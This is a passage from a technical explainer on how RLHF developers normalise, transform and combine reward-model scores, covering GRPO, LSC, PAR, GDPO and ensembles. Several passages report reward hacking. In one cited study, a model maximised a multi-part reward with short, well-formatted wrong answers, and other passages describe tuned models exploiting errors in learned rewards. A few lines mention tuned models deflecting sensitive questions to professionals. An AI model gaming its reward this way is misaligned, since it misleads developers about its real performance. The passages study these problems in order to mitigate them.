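| Subtract the overall mean | −0.75, −0.74 | −1.75, 3.25 | One constant shared by all prompts |
| Also divide by the overall standard deviation | −0.392, −0.387 | −0.91, 1.69 | That constant and the common scale |
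| Subtract each prompt's own mean | −0.005, 0.005 | −2.5, 2.5 | A separate constant for every prompt |
| Also divide by each prompt's own standard deviation | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | A separate constant and scale for every prompt |

Ouyang and colleagues added a single number to all the scores so that the answers written by their contractors had an average score of 0. This is convenient, but it doesn't change the differences between the prompts' constants.

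Dividing rewards by their overall standard deviation can make the result depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Suppose two prompts each have answers scoring 2 and 0. The overall standard deviation is 1, so the gaps stay at 2. Another reward model that fits the comparisons equally well might score the second pair 12 and 10, which raises the standard deviation to 5.1 and shrinks both gaps to 0.39. With $\beta = 1$ and answers that were equally likely before tuning, a language model tuned on the first set of normalised scores gives the better answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the second set. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean score before calculating the overall standard deviation.

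*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems, introduced the last method in the table as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question, 64 in that project, and each answer's score becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group mean replaces the value function, so training doesn't need a second large network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also argues that relative scores suit reward models, since these models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This is a good argument for subtracting the mean, because doing so changes only the overall level of the scores for each question, which the comparisons don't determine.

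Including each answer's own score in the group mean makes little difference. Leave-one-out subtracts the mean score of the other answers instead, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this only multiplies each adjusted score by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. For groups of eight, the factor is 8/7 for every prompt.

The argument from comparisons doesn't justify dividing by the standard deviation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers means that raters split almost evenly, 50.25% to 49.75%, while a gap of 5 means that 99.3% prefer the higher-scoring one. GRPO turns both pairs of scores into −1 and 1. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) interprets GRPO's normalisation as reward shaping that emphasises differences between answers to the same prompt. But only subtracting the mean is potential shaping, and dividing by a different number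 for each prompt can change the optimum.

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread would be easier to justify if the raters' noise varied from prompt to prompt, because the comparisons would then not determine the scale of each prompt's rewards. Even then, giving every prompt the same spread would be a guess about those scales.

### The criticism of dividing by the standard deviation

In 2025, Liu and colleagues criticised dividing by the group's standard deviation in tasks where a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Reinforcement-learning researchers often normalise in a similar way, but usually over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their proposed replacement,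 Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The effect is easy to calculate for groups of eight answers. "Total push" is the average absolute size of the eight adjusted scores.

| Correct answers | Mean only: right, wrong | Total push | With division: right, wrong | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875, −0.125 | 0.22 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.66 |
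| 4 of 8 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 1, −1 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the hard question's total push from 44% of the medium question's to 66%, so the medium question still has more influence. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) overstates the problem when it describes GRPO as pushing hardest on questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and hardly at all on evenly split ones. The extra weight may also be worthwhile, since a rare correct answer to a hard question may be the most useful answer in the batch.

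*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$, the model's success rate on a question, while GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. Under GRPO, a small improvement on a question the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

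Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, but they can favour different models when that isn't possible. Suppose method A solves the first of two questions 97% of the time and never solves the second, while method B solves each 45% of the time. A has the higher average success rate, 48.5% against 45%, but B has the higher total under the arcsine formula, 2.94 against 2.79. So dividing by the standard deviation can affect which model is best, as well as how quickly training reaches it.

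There is less evidence from experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and found that Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's reasoning performance while keeping answers, especially wrong ones, from growing ever longer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length. Dividing by length penalises long wrong answers less, so it is the more likely cause of the growth in length.

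They also leave out the KL penalty, because a program that checks answers stays reliable however far the model moves from its starting point. A learned reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, so training with one usually keeps the penalty, and the sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore still matter.

### Reward variance within a prompt

Small gaps between scores can also be a fault in a reward model because they slow training, which is the best argument for rescaling them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the gaps with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores given to the current language model's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the variance, but multiplying the scores by $c$ multiplies it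 by $c^2$.

The paper proves a lower limit on the time that training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the starting model's average reward variance to the power of $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the learned reward and the true one. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, but the experiments use ordinary sampled updates.

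In the main experiment, a large existing reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. The five learned rewards had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Yet the true reward rose much faster with the more accurate of the high-variance models than with the compressed one.

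Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative sign means little, because there were only six models and one was built to make accuracy look unhelpful. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. This advantage can reverse with longer training, because the language model starts to exploit the learned reward's errors. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting model, but the true reward did not rise as much because that reward model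 was inaccurate.

Putting whole reward models on a common scale didn't help the compressed reward. Dividing by each group's standard deviation might help, since it sets the variance of every group to 1 unless all the scores are equal. But it would also magnify a gap of 0.01 that reflects a real near-tie or a random error in the network. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a small gap comes from compression, a near-tie or an error. Variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so the same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and hardly separate another's.

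### When the constant attaches to the format

So far the constant has depended only on the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a real reward model takes the prompt and the answer as one piece of text. If every answer to a request for a technical article is a technical article, the constant can end up depending on the answer's format instead of the request. The training comparisons can't reveal this, because both answers in each pair have the same format.

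The constants no longer cancel when the language model responds to a request for an advertisement with a technical article. The article gets a higher constant than an advertisement would, so answers to the same prompt have different constants, and training can teach the language model to write articles whatever the user asks for. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help, because it preserves every difference in reward within the group.

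In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either, the tuned model would write the article 53% of the time. After the researchers' correction, the article scored −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19, so the tuned model would write the advertisement 83% of the time.

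The correction adds a small output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of a prompt's answers from the prompt alone. An extra term in the training loss pulls both answers' scores towards this prediction, and the developer subtracts the prediction before fine-tuning. The subtraction shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't have changed the order of the article and the advertisement. The new order must come from the extra term, which changes what the network learns. Wang and colleagues concede that they have no proof that the corrected model ranks such answers properly.

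Their benchmark results are mixed. The correction alone reduced the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0%, and the tuned language model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. Combining it with a correction for the raters' preference for long answers raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67 and recovered most of the lost chat accuracy. These tests do not measure how often a tuned model writes in the wrong format. The example and the average scores by format make the mechanism plausible, but they do not establish how common it is.

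Collecting the missing comparisons would be a more direct remedy. If raters also judged articles against advertisements for the same request, the training loss would penalise a misplaced constant like any other error.

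## Adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward

Developers often train separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning needs a single number per answer, and the simplest way to get one is to add the scores. The per-prompt constants that comparisons leave undetermined don't matter here, because the sum of two such constants is just another per-prompt constant. The scales of the two rewards are a bigger problem.

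### Choosing an exchange rate

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer D gives detailed instructions for doing it alone, while answer C gives basic advice and recommends a professional. D scores 2 points higher than C for helpfulness and 1.5 points lower for harmlessness, so its total is 0.5 higher.

But the scale of each reward depends on how consistently raters judge that quality, not on how much the quality matters. If clearer instructions increased the share of raters who consider C safer from 81.8% to 95.3%, the harmlessness gap would double to 3 and C's total reward would be 1 higher than D's, even though D would be no more dangerous. Raters judge which answer is more helpful in some comparisons and which is more harmless in others, but they never judge whether D's extra help is worth its extra risk.

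The developer has to set the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness by weighting the two rewards, and fixed weights apply the same rate to every answer. With equal weights, 10 extra points of helpfulness make up for a loss of 10 points of harmlessness, however dangerous the answer already is. To avoid this, the developer can apply a concave function to each reward before adding them, so that extra points count for less once an answer is good enough in that respect.

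Applying a nonlinear function to the scores makes the constants that comparisons leave undetermined matter again. The table shows the result of applying $\log\sigma$ to the scores from three reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well. The values in the last column are for two answers that were equally likely before tuning, with a KL penalty weight of 1.

| Scores of the better and worse answer | After applying $\log\sigma$ | Gap | Better answer after tuning |
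|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | −0.127 and −0.693 | 0.566 | 63.8% |
| 12 and 10 | −0.00001 and −0.00005 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
| −8 and −10 | −8.000 and −10.000 | 2.000 | 88.1% |

The comparisons can't tell the developer which row is right, so a curved transformation needs a fixed zero for each prompt.

### From "good" answers to a formula

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to choose both the curve and the zero. They treat each answer as either good or not good, with some probability of being good. The tuned model should then produce the answers that the starting model would produce if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule,

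$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being good gets half the extra weight of one that is certain to be good. Raising the probability that an answer is good to the power $1/\beta$ controls how strongly tuning favours good answers.

Fine-tuning on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ ideally gives a model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. This equals the target if $e^{u/\beta} = p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$, so the right reward is

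$$u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad r_{\text{ref}}(x) = r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. If the reward model adds $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt, including the reference answer's, the constant cancels before the log-sigmoid is applied. With the worse answer in the table as the reference, all three reward models give centred scores of 2 and 0, so they all lead to the first row.

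The slope of the curve is one minus the probability of beating the reference. An extra point of reward therefore raises the curve by almost a full point for an answer far below the reference, but by only about a hundredth of a point for one that already beats it 99% of the time.

For example, suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw rewards multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by 10. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between two such answers if the reference is already good, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

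### Adding logarithms to require both qualities

With two qualities, the goal becomes an answer that is good in both respects. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r_1(x,y) - r_{1,\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r_2(x,y) - r_{2,\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

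Adding the transformed rewards therefore corresponds to a logical AND.

Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats each reference with probability 0.9 with one that beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards, measured from the references, add up to 4.39 for each answer, so training favours neither. After the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of $0.81/0.4455$, or about 1.8.

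Suppose a more extreme answer has a 99.99% chance of beating the helpfulness reference but only a 5% chance of beating the harmlessness reference. Training on the raw sum favours this answer over the balanced one by a factor of 6.5, whereas training on the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 16.

After the transformation, the developer still has to choose an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, but can do so by setting the references. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the transformed rewards, so they adjust the references instead. Suppose an answer is 2 points above both references. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference by 2, a small improvement in the answer's helpfulness becomes worth about four times as much as the same improvement in its harmlessness. The scale of each reward still matters, because more consistent raters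 push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

### The experiment with Anthropic's data

To test the method, Wang and colleagues used two datasets from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each dataset and used prompts from the other half to tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a medium-sized PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better answer.

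In the first experiments, each model was tuned for either helpfulness or harmlessness alone. At every KL divergence from the starting model, models trained on the transformed reward did better than models trained on the raw reward, according to both evaluators. The transformed reward also led to fewer very low scores and fewer suspiciously high ones. Models trained on it were much less likely than those trained on the raw reward to format helpful answers as lists or to answer sensitive questions by advising the user to consult a professional.

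An answer counted as a win on both qualities together if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on each. The transformed sum again produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, among weights from 0.1 to 0.9. It also did better when the researchers kept the best of up to 191 sampled answers instead of tuning the model. Answers chosen this way stay close to what the starting model would write, so there is little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute most of this gain to the AND effect.

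This is good evidence that the method achieves its stated goal, at least for the small models of 2024. It is weaker evidence that the goal is right, because the test defined a win as a logical AND. The evaluator for the combined test also learned from the same preferences as the reward models, so it could share some of their biases.

In another test, the researchers tried each part of the transformation separately. Only subtracting the reference made no difference, as the theory predicts for a per-prompt shift. Applying $\log\sigma$ without a reference did worse than the raw reward.

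### Overlapping judgements

The independence assumption makes little difference in the example with the factor of 1.8. However the two judgements are related, the balanced answer has a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 of being good in both respects, and the other answer has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the factor is always between 1.78 and 2.05.

The independence assumption matters more for answers close to the reference. Suppose a developer trains one reward model for harmlessness and another for politeness, and raters nearly always give the same verdict on both. An answer with a 50% chance of being good in each respect is good in both about half the time, but multiplying the probabilities gives 25%. In effect, the developer has counted one quality twice. Developers who train several reward models for the same quality usually average the scores instead.

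### Setting the reference

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference only for harmlessness. A refusal is not a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that reward they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the answers' scores.

Suppose two answers score 2 and 0. With a reference of −5, the gap between the transformed rewards is only 0.006, so training does little to improve the answer further. With a reference of 5, the gap is 1.96, close to the raw gap of 2. Using a percentile keeps the reference in a useful range, but it also defines "good" relative to the starting model. If nearly all of that model's answers to a hard question are wrong, an answer can count as good just by being less wrong than most.

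Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use a single threshold for all prompts in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They borrow a curve from economics in which each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction. They tested it on the same Anthropic data with the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged, doubled harmlessness scores below 0, and replaced each harmlessness score $r$ above 0 with $\log(r+1)$. An automated judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties, and in 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

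Much of this benefit may have come from giving more weight to harmful answers. The plain sum in this test weighted the two rewards equally, and replacing the logarithm with a straight line hardly changed the results. A weighted sum could have tested this explanation. It could also resolve the apparent conflict with the finding that a constant reference makes training worse, and with the fact that comparisons don't fix what a score of 0 means across prompts.

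### When "good in every respect" is the wrong goal

A logical AND counts every failure as equally bad. Suppose a developer has ten rewards, and one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each. Its chance of being good on all ten is 35%. Another answer has a 99% chance on nine of them but only a 40% chance on harmlessness, so its chance of being good on all ten is 37%. The transformed sum ranks the second answer higher, even though it will probably fail on harmlessness. The developer could raise the harmlessness reference, but would then have to decide how much more a harmlessness failure matters than other failures, which the weights were supposed to specify.

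*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a related rule that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. A written policy defines what counts as a safety score of 0, so the method doesn't need a reference answer to set that zero.

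Training here uses the product itself instead of its logarithm, which limits how much an unsafe answer can lose. A safe but useless answer earns 0, the same as a dangerous one, so the reward alone doesn't train the model to prefer the safe answer. The helpfulness score reduces this problem by also giving credit for refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives. In a controlled comparison, the method produced safer answers than refusal training on requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses. The researchers didn't compare the product with a sum, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

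### Using the probability itself

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also start from the probability of beating a reference answer but leave out the logarithm. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over several reference answers if the developer has them. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the LSC reward has no lower limit.

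Raising an answer from 6 points below the reference to 5 points below adds almost 1 to the LSC reward but only 0.004 to the PAR reward. LSC therefore rewards improvement most in the worst answers, while PAR rewards it most in answers near the reference.

Fu and colleagues tuned the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO on a single reward and compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with PAR, 67.0% with rewards rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, 47.6% with LSC, and 0.1% with the raw reward. On MT-Bench, the starting model scored 4.56, compared with 4.82 after tuning with LSC and 5.06 with PAR.

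The results favour PAR in this setting, but the KL penalty was so weak that training on the raw reward failed completely. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had compared methods at similar KL divergences. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to time the end of training so precisely. Fu and colleagues think this is because the value function used in PPO learns bounded rewards more easily. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function. On one model trained with GRPO, the final win rate was slightly higher for the raw reward, at about 84% against 81% for PAR.

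Two of their other findings bear on the LSC argument. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten, while applying the logistic function without a reference did substantially worse. When the reward model put an answer's probability of beating the reference above about 0.8, that probability no longer tracked an independent judge's preferences well, which supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that reward models can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

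PAR was designed for a single reward. The sum of two PAR rewards would be the expected number of qualities on which an answer is good, so it wouldn't act as a logical AND. An answer certain to be both helpful and harmful would get 1, the same as an answer with a 50% chance of being helpful and a 50% chance of being harmless.

### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who use GRPO usually add the rewards and then normalise the totals within each group of answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the model writes two answers and two programs each check them, awarding 0 or 1. If one answer passes one check and the other passes none, the normalised totals are 0.71 and −0.71. The totals are the same if the first answer passes both checks. The paper's method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy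 Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding, so the answer that passes both checks gets 1.41. A final step rescales the whole batch, which doesn't change the balance between the rewards.

Separate normalisation also puts learned rewards on a common scale. If the rewards are added before normalising, the one with the larger spread dominates. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out that the other reward's influence shrinks by exactly the ratio of their standard deviations. It also found that normalising separately worked better on a small language model, most clearly on school mathematics problems.

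*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a learned preference score for images with a score for how faithfully an image follows its prompt. Training on either score alone made the other worse. Training on both scores with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, while training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 6.8%.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards before normalising gives two answers with the same weighted total the same update, while normalising each reward separately generally doesn't. This is an advantage if a developer has chosen the weights carefully, because two answers with the same total should then be treated alike. There is little reason to preserve the total when it comes from two learned rewards with unrelated scales.

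But giving the two rewards equal spread also sets an exchange rate between them, and that rate changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose D now leads C by 2 points for helpfulness and trails by only 0.01 for harmlessness. If these are the only two answers in the group, separate normalisation gives D 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for harmlessness, so the 0.01 deficit cancels the 2-point lead. LSC would keep the harmlessness difference small.

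Most of the evidence for GDPO comes from rewards that a program can check. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave 0% correct formatting.

### Easy rewards and hard rewards

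Even when rewards share a common scale, training can improve the easiest one while making the others worse. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues gave a model equal rewards for correct mathematics, correct format and suitable length. Over five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong.

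The remedy gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% with fixed weights to 60.7%, but correct formatting fell from 94.4% to 70.2%. The equally weighted average of accuracy, format and length fell from 75.4 to 66.8. The new model is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length, which seems reasonable here but contradicts the equal weights used in the average. The method also assumes that all rewards have comparable scales, so it can't provide the scale that learned rewards lack.

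Liu, Dong and colleagues found that changing the reward weights often had little effect. With a seven-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on length hardly changed how many answers to competition problems were too long. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

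A developer could apply the same rule to learned rewards by counting helpfulness only when an answer's harmlessness score exceeds a threshold. But if the threshold were fixed, the share of answers that exceed it would depend on the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for each prompt. Using the harmlessness score of a reference answer to the same prompt as the threshold would avoid this.

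## Averaging several reward models trained for the same purpose

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores, hoping the models make different mistakes. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. One reason to use an ensemble is that models with the same accuracy on test comparisons can give different scores to the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

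In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared 25 reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. The largest models ranked about 71% of test pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between models. But two of these models agreed on the best of 16 new summaries 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network, and 40% of the time if they didn't. Using one model to pick the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from that model by 2.21, but raised the average score from models built on other pretrained networks by only 1.68.

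### Disagreement about constants, units and rankings

If two models pick different summaries, at least one of the models is wrong. Models can also give different scores because they add different constants to every score for a prompt or measure reward in different units. These differences are harmless when a developer uses each model alone, but they can change the result when the developer combines the models.

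*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from several reward models. The first takes their mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the minimum. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance between the models' scores, which penalises answers on which the models disagree.

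Suppose model A scores answer 1 at 5 and answer 2 at 4, and model B scores them at 0 and 2. The table shows which answer each rule picks with $\lambda = 0.5$, and gives the combined scores of answers 1 and 2 in brackets.

| Scores | Model A | Model B | Minimum | Mean | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 5, 4 | 0, 2 | answer 2 (0, 2) | answer 2 (2.5, 3) | answer 2 (−0.63, 2.5) |
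| A lowered by 6 | −1, −2 | 0, 2 | answer 1 (−1, −2) | answer 2 (−0.5, 0) | answer 1 (−0.63, −2) |
| B also divided by 4 | −1, −2 | 0, 0.5 | answer 1 (−1, −2) | answer 1 (−0.5, −0.75) | answer 1 (−0.63, −1.53) |

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal that A's scores are 6 lower, but this change makes the minimum and the variance penalty select the other answer. The mean still selects the same answer because every answer's mean score falls by 3. Dividing B's scores by 4 does change which answer has the higher mean, because the gap between B's scores for the two answers becomes smaller than the gap between A's. After either change, A still ranks answer 1 higher and B still ranks answer 2 higher.

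Models trained in the same way on the same labels should have roughly the same unit, but models from different developers may have quite different units.

### How constants change a variance penalty

Write $r_i$ for the score that model $i$ gives an answer and $c_i$ for a constant added to all of that model's scores for the prompt. The variance between the models becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i + c_i) = \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, c_i).$$

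The middle term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the choice. The covariance does, because it is the average of $(c_i - \bar c)\,r_i$ over the models, where $\bar c$ is the mean constant. In an ensemble of $k$ models, it changes the weight of model $i$ from $1/k$ to

$$\frac{1}{k}\big[1 - 2\lambda(c_i - \bar c)\big].$$

Subtracting 6 from all of A's scores puts A's constant 3 below the mean of the two constants and B's constant 3 above it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights change from ½ each to 2 for A and −1 for B. Apart from the effect of the original variance penalty, a lower score from B now raises an answer's combined score.

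A theoretical paper from 2026 derives all three rules from a single formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each answer as uncertain and replace it with

$$-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

This formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is small. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so the penalty in the table corresponds to $\beta = 1$. Hahami and colleagues note that for other distributions the variance penalty can push the result below every model's score. In the table, the models score answer 1 at 5 and 0, but the variance penalty brings the result down to −0.63. The formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.69.

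The formula's result still depends on the constants. With $\beta = 1$, lowering A by 6 multiplies A's term in the sum by $e^6$, or about 400, and changes the choice to answer 1. The formula counts a difference between two arbitrary constants as if it were uncertainty about the answer's quality.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the average disagreement about a prompt's answers is the variance of the models' constants plus the disagreement that varies from answer to answer. For the scores as trained, the average variance is 3.63, of which 3.06 comes from A's higher average score for the prompt and 0.56 from the different rankings. Putting each model's scores on a common scale over a whole dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the constants can still differ from prompt to prompt.

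### Centring the scores during training

Eisenstein and colleagues recognised in 2023 that the minimum and the median are "meaningless" if the models have different constants. They therefore added a term to the reward-model loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big[r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big]^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

The constant doesn't affect the first part, and the second part is lowest when the scores sum to zero. (The paper prints the second part with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would reward large sums, so it must be meant as a penalty.) If raters had compared the two answers in the example, A's scores would become 0.5 and −0.5, and B's −1 and 1. Taking the minimum would then select answer 2, whatever the constants were before.

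With one pair per prompt, the term costs nothing in accuracy, because it affects only the constant. With $n$ answers and all pairs compared, the squared sums add up to

$$(n-2)\sum_i r_i^2 + \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2.$$

For three or more answers, the first part also pulls each score towards zero, which slightly narrows the gaps between scores. For example, the gaps shrink by about 5% for answers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

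The training library documented in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* offers this term as an option, with the same recommended weight of 0.01, but leaves it off by default. The term centres the scores for each prompt separately, so it does more than subtracting the model's average score, though the documentation presents the two as alternatives. How well the centring carries over to new prompts depends on how the network generalises.

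### Centring, standardising and voting afterwards

Developers who use existing reward models can't change the training loss, but they can adjust the scores before combining them. For the table, suppose a reference answer to the same prompt scores 3 under A and 1 under B.

| Treatment | What it removes | Choice in the example | After dividing B's scores by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each model's mean for the prompt, then average | Constants | answer 2 | answer 1 |
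| Also divide by each model's standard deviation for the prompt | Constants and units | tie | tie |
| Average the probabilities of beating the reference answer | Constants | answer 2 | answer 1 |
| Add up ranks | Constants, units and gap sizes | tie | tie |

Centring doesn't change which answer is chosen if the developer takes the mean, but it gives the minimum a clear meaning, namely the smallest advantage over an average answer that any of the models assigns. That average still depends on which answers the developer sampled.

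*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing between candidate answers when judgements differ, standardises each reward model's scores across the candidates for a prompt. This removes differences in unit between the models but, like GRPO's normalisation, can give a near-tie the same score gap as a clear preference. *DARC* notes that the developer needs all the candidates before scoring any of them, which is awkward if training scores one answer at a time.

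Using a reference answer avoids that delay. Model A then gives the two answers probabilities of 88% and 73%, and model B gives them 27% and 73%, so answer 2 wins on average. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one model with an extreme score can't decide the result. They still depend on the unit, since dividing B's scores by 4 changes its probabilities to 44% and 56%. Averaging also suits models trained to measure the same quality better than the logical AND of log-sigmoids, which *CSPF* (2026) uses as a baseline for combining reward models.

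The unit is easier to correct than the constant because comparisons contain information about the unit. Suppose B's scores for the two answers differ by 0.5 on a set of held-out pairs, and raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 corresponds to that percentage, so the developer should multiply B's scores by 4. Afrin and Shihab also recommend fitting the models' scores to a common target on held-out data. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number preserves the difference between near-ties and clear preferences.

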